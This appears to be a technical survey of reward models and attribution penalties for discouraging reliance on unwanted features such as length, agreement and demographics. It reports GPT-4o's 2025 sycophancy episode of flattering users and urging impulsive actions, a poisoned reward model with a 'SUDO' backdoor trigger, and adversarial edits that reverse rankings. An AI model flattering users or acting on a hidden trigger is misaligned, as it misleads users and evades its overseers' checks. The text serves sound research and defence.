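# Attribution penalties for reward models: training preference models not to rely on unwanted features

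## Reward models, unwanted features and what it means to rely on one

Developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant partly by using comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The comparisons usually also contain patterns the raters didn't intend. If longer answers win more often, or answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score length and agreement as well as quality. One remedy is an attribution penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the score's estimated dependence on an unwanted feature. The estimate comes from an attribution method, a procedure that assigns a value to how much each input or internal feature contributes to a model's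 output.

### Learning a score from pairs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe how developers usually build a reward model. They start from a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers. They then replace its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward.

Training needs some link between scores and choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, an account of paired comparisons from 1952, under which the probability that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Fitting the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood then gives a loss, here in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

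$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, scores each response. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the pair's loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13.

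The difference inside the brackets is the preference margin. The loss depends on the scores only through this margin, so a reward model could add the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt and fit the data equally well, as Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma. Training can therefore draw only on differences between the two responses, which may include correctness but also length or tone.

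Once the reward model is trained, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant (the "policy") so that its responses score highly. A second term in the training objective keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of the model it started from. If the reward model wrongly rewards a feature, the policy can raise its score by producing that feature.

### The reward model inside DPO

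Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the reinforcement learning objective just described, whose best policy has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. One can solve the same relation for the reward. It comes out as a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes the response than the starting model does, plus a term left over from the rescaling. That last term would require a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

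$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\big[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, called the reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective ties the policy to the reference. The implicit reward of a response is $u_\theta(x,y)$, and the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards is again the preference margin. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, relative to the reference, has a margin of about 0.14. A language model under DPO is thus also a reward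 model, and an unwanted feature can drive its margin as it can drive an explicit score.

However, explicit and implicit reward models do not always learn the same thing. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and four hand-written responses expressing agreement were preferred over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models kept an accuracy of 1, while the implicit ones fell to about 0.02, far below chance.

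Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal summary of a response, and paraphrases tend to have similar summaries. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, and training that raises the reward for one wording can lower it for another wording of the same thought. The experiment is small and artificial. When they trained on a general chat dataset and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

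### Why the pairs leave the choice of features open

In that experiment, models trained on identical data with an identical loss ranked the training pairs equally well by different means. This is an example of underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) applies the term to a task where several predictive features leave a similar signature in the training data, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of them will stay relevant later.

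Suppose that in every training pair the preferred response is correct and agrees with the user, while the rejected response does neither. A score that rises with correctness and a score that rises with agreement can then produce the same margins and hence the same loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, note that two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned. Which one the model uses must therefore depend on something else, such as the architecture or the features that the pre-trained model already makes easy to read. The difference shows only on responses that have one feature without the other. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, illustrate this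 with a reward model that learns from mostly agreeable preferred responses and then ranks a test pair wrongly because the better response does not flatter the user.

A reward model can learn to rely on an unwanted feature even when the feature correlates imperfectly with the preference label. Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. A model that scored only this phrase could reduce the average loss from 0.69 to about 0.50. Judging correctness could reduce it further, but that may require knowledge, while spotting the phrase requires almost none. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not help, because the phrase would still predict the label in 80% of them.

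Held-out accuracy is a poor check for reliance on an unwanted feature, because the feature normally correlates with preference in the held-out pairs too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three control tasks where learned rewards reached test accuracies as high as 99.5% but still led to policies that scored poorly on the true reward. Removing the non-causal features from the input fixed some of these failures, which is fairly direct evidence that the learned rewards had been using them. For language, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. They diverged more when their pre-training had started from different random seeds, which are unrelated to human preferences. Such disagreement shows that the preference pairs didn't fully determine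 what the models learned, but it doesn't identify which features they relied on.

### Encoding, relying and expressing

It is ambiguous to say that a model "uses" a feature, and this matters when someone wants to penalise that use. A neural network processes text in layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers and computes another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The activations at one layer for a given text are a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

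Take a model that reads résumés and answers yes or no to an interview. An applicant's first name often gives away gender. The model encodes gender if its activations carry that information, whether or not any later computation draws on it. It relies on gender to the degree that its answer would change if the applicant's gender changed and all else stayed the same. It expresses gender if the output itself contains it, for instance in the reasons given for a rejection. (Fel and colleagues use "expression" more broadly, for a concept's presence in activations as well as in outputs; the narrower sense keeps it apart from encoding.)

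In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) describe models that relied on race and gender without mentioning either in their reasoning. They showed models from 2024 and 2025 real résumés with the applicant's name altered to signal race and gender. Under a bare prompt with an instruction against bias, interview rates hardly differed. After they added realistic detail, such as a company's name and its description of its own culture, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over White and female over male applicants. They searched the reasoning that models gave for such decisions and found no mention of race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal.

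To test whether models encoded race and gender, they used open models, whose activations outsiders can read and edit. They used a separate synthetic dataset to find where the activations represented race and gender, then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps in interview rates shrank to under 2.5 points in every case, so the models had encoded this information and largely relied on it in their decisions.

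Measured reliance varies widely between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares thirteen models and reports gender gaps from 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku) to 1.92 points in favour of men (GPT-3.5-turbo). Two models, including GPT-5.4-mini, had no measurable gap. A net gap can understate reliance because effects in opposite directions cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the man got a yes in 1,750 résumé pairs, and only the woman did in 827. Unless sampling noise explains many of these results, gender changed the answer in far more pairs than the difference between the two counts suggests.

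A model can also encode a feature without visibly reflecting it in its output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations represented a user as an expert. They found that stating the user's race or gender shifted this internal estimate even when the question stayed the same, but the reading level of the model's answers largely did not change with it. Reliance has to be judged separately for each output, since a model may rely on a feature for one output and not for another. In a hiring task, pushing the activations of Llama-3-8B away from "expert" cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But Fuentes and Mueller add that Llama's ordinary decisions depended on other attributes, so an output can respond to an artificial change in a feature that normally has little effect on it.

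The output of interest in a reward model is the score, or the margin under DPO. According to Fel and colleagues, a reward model may detect that a response agrees with the user, but it should not score the response higher for that reason. Reliance is not always a fault, since a model that refuses harmful requests has to rely on recognising them.

In causal inference, not relying on a feature is called counterfactual invariance, which Wang and colleagues define as a reward that stays the same whatever value the unwanted feature takes. It can be hard to change that feature while holding all else equal. A name is easy to swap, but halving a response's length usually changes its content too. Even swapping names may not be enough to test for reliance on race. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps with anonymised résumés when the résumés mentioned a historically Black college, although a college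 can also signal prestige or region.

### Probes, concept directions and attribution

Researchers usually find out what a model encodes by using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a feature from the model's activations. If a probe can tell men's résumés from women's at some layer, then gender is readable there. But a probe can also score well by memorising individual words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Nor does a probe's success show whether the model relies on the feature. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that models learn to encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that in synthetic tasks probes could detect properties distributed through the data as random noise.

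A model's output can also depend on activations from which probes can barely decode the feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from the activations at those positions, but these activations no longer influenced the answer.

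Showing that a model relies on a property therefore requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the main task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar test to a probe for truthfulness, after splitting the activations into many simpler features. Switching off the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as switching off a set chosen with regard to how active the features were.

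Many interventions use a concept direction, the direction in which activations move when a feature changes. The simplest way to find one is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average activation with it. Fuentes and Mueller found their expertise direction this way, comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by self-described beginners. A probe also yields a direction, but it is trained to detect the feature. A probe for agreement, for example, might subtract general politeness because doing so makes agreement easier to detect, even though politeness doesn't change when agreement does. Fel and colleagues therefore prefer the difference of means, provided that the two sets of examples differ in the feature and little else.

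Attribution methods split the network at a chosen layer and treat the part that turns that layer's activations into the score or margin as the readout. They then estimate how the readout's output changes when the activations change along the concept direction. In the résumé case, a method might delete the gender component, or replace it with another applicant's, and record how far the score moves. Fel and colleagues argue that whether the score depends on gender can be determined only from the model's own computation, since an outside judge can see only that a résumé mentions gender. An attribution penalty discourages the estimated dependence during training without requiring the feature to disappear from the activations.

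The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the direction represents the unwanted feature. If a gender direction also encodes years of experience, for example, the penalty will discourage reliance on experience as well. If the model also encodes gender in another direction, the attribution can be close to zero even though changing a name still changes the output. A counterfactual test, which edits the text and compares the outputs, does not require finding the right direction, but it is difficult to change one feature of the text without changing others.

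## What audits show reward models and assistants respond to

An audit measures what a finished model responds to, without retraining it. Some auditors label the features of existing responses and check how scores vary with them. Others run counterfactual tests, in which they rewrite a response to change one feature. Both kinds of audit have found that reward models respond to features other than quality. But the measured size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how well the auditors separate a feature from whatever usually comes with it.

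### Estimating a feature's weight from existing pairs

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on general preference data for tasks such as summarisation. The other was also trained on an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful dialogue in each pair.

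GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. Revel and colleagues call the other 17 "spoiler" features, which a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a linear regression:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

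Here $t_i$ is either dialogue of pair $i$, $r(t_i)$ is its score, and $t_i(\tau)$ equals 1 if the dialogue has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for what the two dialogues share, mainly the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the "feature imprint", is how many points higher the score is when the feature is present and the other labelled features are the same.

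The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The model trained on the Anthropic data therefore put much more weight on harmlessness, an intended feature, and less on eloquence, though eloquence still affected its scores.

However, an imprint is only an association, so if eloquent responses also tend to be better in some way that none of the 19 labels covers, the regression attributes that difference to eloquence. The labels are another weakness, since some changed when Revel and colleagues used a different language model to assign them. Because $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything a pair has in common, only pairs whose two dialogues differ in a feature help estimate that feature's coefficient. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or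 harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the imprints of these two features are estimated from a minority of the pairs.

The second model still scored the rejected dialogue higher in 26% of pairs, though this may be partly because some human labels are noisy or mistaken. Excluding ties, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. This gap could also come from a bias that GPT-4 Turbo shares with the reward models.

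Revel and colleagues also had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant link to the new errors. The odds of an error rose by 13% when the preferred dialogue became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. The effects are small, but they come from changing the text, which is closer to a test of reliance than the regression is.

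### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to correct for the unintended changes that come with a rewrite. They measure reliance as an average treatment effect, the average change in reward when only the feature goes from absent to present. They ask GPT-4o to rewrite each response so that the feature changes, then ask it to rewrite the result so that the feature changes back. The original drops out of the comparison. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$ that starts with the feature, the estimate is

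$$\delta = R\big(x,\, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For a response that starts without the feature, the order of the rewrites is reversed. Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so a change that GPT-4o makes every time should cancel.

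Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of group averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

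In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be near zero. They varied how strongly length correlated with positive sentiment in the reviews, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The estimate from the plain comparison followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted down, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

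They also prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the reward without interacting with the feature. Typo correction fits the first assumption well, but length is a harder case. One of their samples, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. The score rose to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened the list by adding explanation, then fell to 0.163 when the list was shortened again. A single rewrite would put the effect of length at 0.040, while the double rewrite puts it at about 0.010. Even this smaller figure may include the value of information that the longer version had and the shorter one lost, because rewriting twice cannot cancel a change that happens in only one direction.

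Sometimes the feature to be varied makes no sense for the text. When asked to vary the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites, since there is no ground truth for rewrite quality.

When applied to several leading reward models of the time, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the plain comparison did. The researchers conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models had been designed to correct another's biases, including length. The method's estimates indicate that it improved less on length than it first appeared to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

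### Comparing reward models with people

A treatment effect shows that changing a feature changes the score, but people may want the score to change. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared the scores with human votes. They used the double-rewrite method to make 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

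The reward models gave the higher score to the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs. People favoured structure about as often, and the models' scores went against the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. The models scored the longer version higher in just 60.1% of pairs. The mismatch with people was greater for jargon and vagueness, where the models' scores went against the majority in more than half of the pairs.

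On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the more agreeable response about as often overall as people did, but they disagreed with the majority of people in 40.6% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the responses. These models favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Findings about language models prompted as judges therefore may not apply to trained reward models.

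The training data already contained part of the pattern. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, having more of an unwanted feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' preference (0.36). The models seem to have amplified a weak signal for jargon. However, the samples are small and cover only single questions in English.

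### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how often a reward model scores the better response higher. To test the effect of length, they generated a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer for school mathematics problems. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A reward model that judged only correctness would rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

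An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct answer only at chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked it when it was the wordier one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. A penalty for relying on length would therefore need to cover preferences for both longer and shorter answers.

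In the same audit, one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tended to give *higher* scores to longer responses across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.267. This raw correlation can be misleading, because the longer responses may contain more of what the prompt asked for.

Hedging had a more consistent effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When the correct answer carried this phrase and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher if it was stated directly. The order of the answer options also mattered, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

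The test for agreement used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in between 23.7% of cases (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) and 63.3% (the DeBERTa model). The newer model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured it in 58.3%.

This is a direct test, because the candidate answers stay the same and only the user's message changes. But not every change in the ranking is deference. The DeBERTa model chose correct suggestions only 60.2% of the time, even though the test used only questions it had previously answered correctly, so much of its response may be a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. The Allen Institute model fits sycophancy better, since it followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues tried to remove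 a concept direction for agreement from the activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or causing some other problem, and penalties that rely on such a direction may face the same difficulty.

They also tested whether rewards correlate with the writing style of particular language models. For each response, they compared the probability one language model assigned to the text with the probabilities assigned by a panel of others. Rewards correlated only weakly with this measure. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These correlations were measured across existing responses, so differences in quality between the language models could explain part of them.

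Other recent work defines features by simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters for length, line breaks for paragraphs, exclamation marks, and pairs of asterisks for bold text. These counts are exactly reproducible, but they overlap, since a long response usually has more line breaks too. *BiasReducer* (2026) deals with this overlap by selecting ordinary pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much formatting, and lost the human vote. This avoids the side effects of rewriting, but the selected pairs are deliberately hard, so an error rate on them is weak evidence of how often length misleads a reward model in ordinary use. Length may also be tied to less visible features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the ones most likely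 to change with it.

### How easily a ranking reverses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for small edits that reverse a correct ranking, rather than choosing a feature and measuring its effect. For the first kind of edit, the researchers use the gradient of the reward to find the five tokens in each response to which the score is most sensitive. GPT-4o then rephrases the text at those points. They repeat this up to 15 times, stopping when the ranking reverses. For the second kind, they append a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five such pairs.

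Each cell in the table gives the result on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs first, then the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reversal rates count only pairs that the model initially ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Correct at first (%) | Reversed by rephrasing (%) | Reversed by added phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 / 28.4 | 41.0 / 63.1 | 36.0 / 85.0 |
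| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 / 28.4 | 37.8 / 64.1 | 33.1 / 71.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 / 14.4 | 53.2 / 60.0 | 76.0 / 99.4 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9 / 63.6 | 30.7 / 27.7 | 26.6 / 23.9 |

The last model was trained on deliberately corrupted data, in which preferences were reversed whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO". Adding that word reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. Without the word, it was the most stable model in the table, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily have judged it the safest of the four.

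The reversal rates measure how often a determined search finds a harmful edit, not how often ordinary variation in wording would reverse a ranking. The TruthfulQA figures are also based on few pairs, since three of the models ranked fewer than a third of the pairs correctly before any edits.

The edits also probably don't all preserve what people care about. In one published example, the edited version of serious advice about drinking opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which is a worse thing to say to someone in distress. A reader might also reasonably trust an answer less if it has a safety warning attached. Some reversals may therefore reflect a real change in quality. The study then uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features, to detect and correct the reversals.

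### From the reward model to the assistant

All of these audits measure only reward model scores. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether assistants learn the biases they measured, and Reber and colleagues did not establish how a reward model's sensitivity affects an assistant trained on it. The best-known case in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

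OpenAI rates responses during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. The audits of reward models give reason to expect this kind of failure, but the evidence for OpenAI's explanation is limited. The company calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that retrained the model without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

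OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of its evaluations tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Flattery can raise both users' approval and a reward based on their ratings, so a trial like this can miss the same problem that the reward misses. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company released the update anyway. It has since said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The episode concerns one model from the spring of 2025 and is not evidence of how sycophantic later assistants are.

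An assistant's habits can also have other causes. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which responses grew longer during reinforcement learning although the reward came from a written checklist, not a reward model trained on preferences. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something made up 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer responses met more of them. An audit that finds a length bias in a reward model and long answers in the assistant therefore does not show that one caused the other. Testing for causation would require training the same assistant against two reward models that differ in little besides their reliance on length.

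## How a penalty on attribution is defined and computed

In the form that Fel and colleagues use, an attribution penalty turns the training loss into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the task loss, such as the Bradley-Terry or DPO loss, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The vector $z$ is the activation at a chosen layer, and $v$ is a unit-length concept direction for the unwanted feature. The attribution $\nu(z,v)$ estimates how much the output depends on the activation's position along $v$. The loss includes the square of this attribution, so it penalizes negative dependence as much as positive. A penalty on length therefore also discourages a preference for short answers.

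The non-negative number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attribution penalty relative to the task loss. Fel and colleagues start from a stricter problem, in which training minimises the task loss while keeping the mean squared attribution below a fixed limit. The sum replaces this limit with a penalty, and a finite $\lambda$ does not guarantee that the attribution stays below the limit.

### A reward with two features

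The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a reward model with only two weights:

$$r = w_1\cdot\text{quality} + w_2\cdot\text{agreement}$$

Suppose that in every training pair one response is higher by 1 on both quality and agreement with the user, and raters prefer it 90% of the time. Its reward exceeds the other's by $w_1 + w_2$. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the logistic function maps this difference to a probability of 0.9, which happens when $w_1 + w_2 = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The data therefore determine only the sum of the weights. The weights (2.20, 0), (1.10, 1.10) and (0, 2.20) all fit the pairs equally well.

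Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1.10, 1.10). In every pair, the two responses differ by the same amount on both features, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both weights (−0.4 at the start), and the weights grow equally until their sum reaches 2.20.

The reward changes by $w_2$ when agreement changes by 1, so $w_2$ is the attribution to agreement. Adding $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss penalizes this attribution. For any positive $\lambda$, the only minimum is now (2.20, 0), which has the lowest possible task loss and no penalty. Training is slower when $\lambda$ is small, because the weights first approach (1.10, 1.10) and then $w_2$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda$.

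The two models differ on a pair where the better answer disagrees with the user, so that the preference margin is $w_1 - w_2$. The model trained without the penalty has a margin of 0 and gives the better answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The penalised model has a margin of 2.20 and gives it a 90% chance. This improvement depends on penalising the right feature. If $w_1$ had been penalised by mistake, training would have ended at (0, 2.20), and the better answer's chance would be 10%.

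In this example the penalty doesn't worsen the fit, because the model can fit the pairs without using agreement. Real raters may favour agreement for its own sake. Suppose that half the pairs are as before. In the other half, the two responses are equally good but one scores 1 higher on agreement, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the best weights are (1.79, 0.41). With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are (2.04, 0.15), and with $\lambda = 1$ they are (2.17, 0.02). As $\lambda$ grows, the weight on agreement shrinks but never reaches zero, and the model fits the raters' choices slightly worse.

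### From marked pixels to concept directions

Drucker and LeCun showed in 1992 that penalising all of a network's input gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each input, can help it generalise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, aimed the penalty at particular inputs. An annotator marks which inputs, such as pixels or words, should not matter for an example, and training minimises

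$$\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability that example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the weights small.

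Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and many should be small when an example is far from the decision boundary. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs, since annotators make mistakes. They recommend setting $\lambda_1$ so that the penalty and the classification loss have similar magnitudes, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

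Their penalty applies to the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. With two classes, this gradient equals $1-2p$ times the gradient of the logit, the score that the logistic function turns into the probability $p$. The penalty is therefore close to zero for predictions near 50%, however strongly they depend on a marked input, and nearly as large as a penalty on the logit's gradient for confident predictions.

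Some later papers, including *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) and one by Fel and colleagues, describe the method as a penalty on the gradient of the *loss*. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its loss is only 0.01 times as large as the gradient of its logit, whereas the gradient in the original formula is 0.98 times as large. A model could therefore largely avoid a penalty on the loss gradient by fitting the training labels confidently, even if it used the shortcut to do so. Fel and colleagues make the same objection for a linear model with squared loss, where this penalty is zero whenever the model fits the labels exactly. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), restates the original formula with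 log-probabilities and calls the general approach "explanation regularization".

Specifying a mask requires knowing what the model should ignore. When nobody knows this, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. After training each one, they mark the inputs whose gradients are largest, often those with gradients at least 0.67 times the maximum, and add them to the inputs penalised in the next model. An expert then compares the models and picks the one that relies on sensible inputs.

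Erion and colleagues generalised the idea in what they call attribution priors. The penalty can be any differentiable function of the attributions, and the attributions can come from any differentiable method:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the table of attributions for all examples and features, and $\Omega$ turns it into a single number. Developers no longer have to specify which features are irrelevant. One of the paper's penalties favours similar attributions for neighbouring pixels, another does the same for interacting genes, and a third concentrates attribution on a few features. Erion and colleagues also argue against using plain gradients, because an output can depend heavily on a feature even when it is no longer sensitive to small changes in that feature.

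Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted instead to keep attributions stable, so that nearly identical images would not get very different explanations. For each training example, their method attributes the change in loss between that example and nearby inputs to the input features, finds the nearby input that gives the largest attributions, and penalises their size. If the attributions are approximated crudely, with a single gradient, the method reduces to the 1992 penalty on all input gradients.

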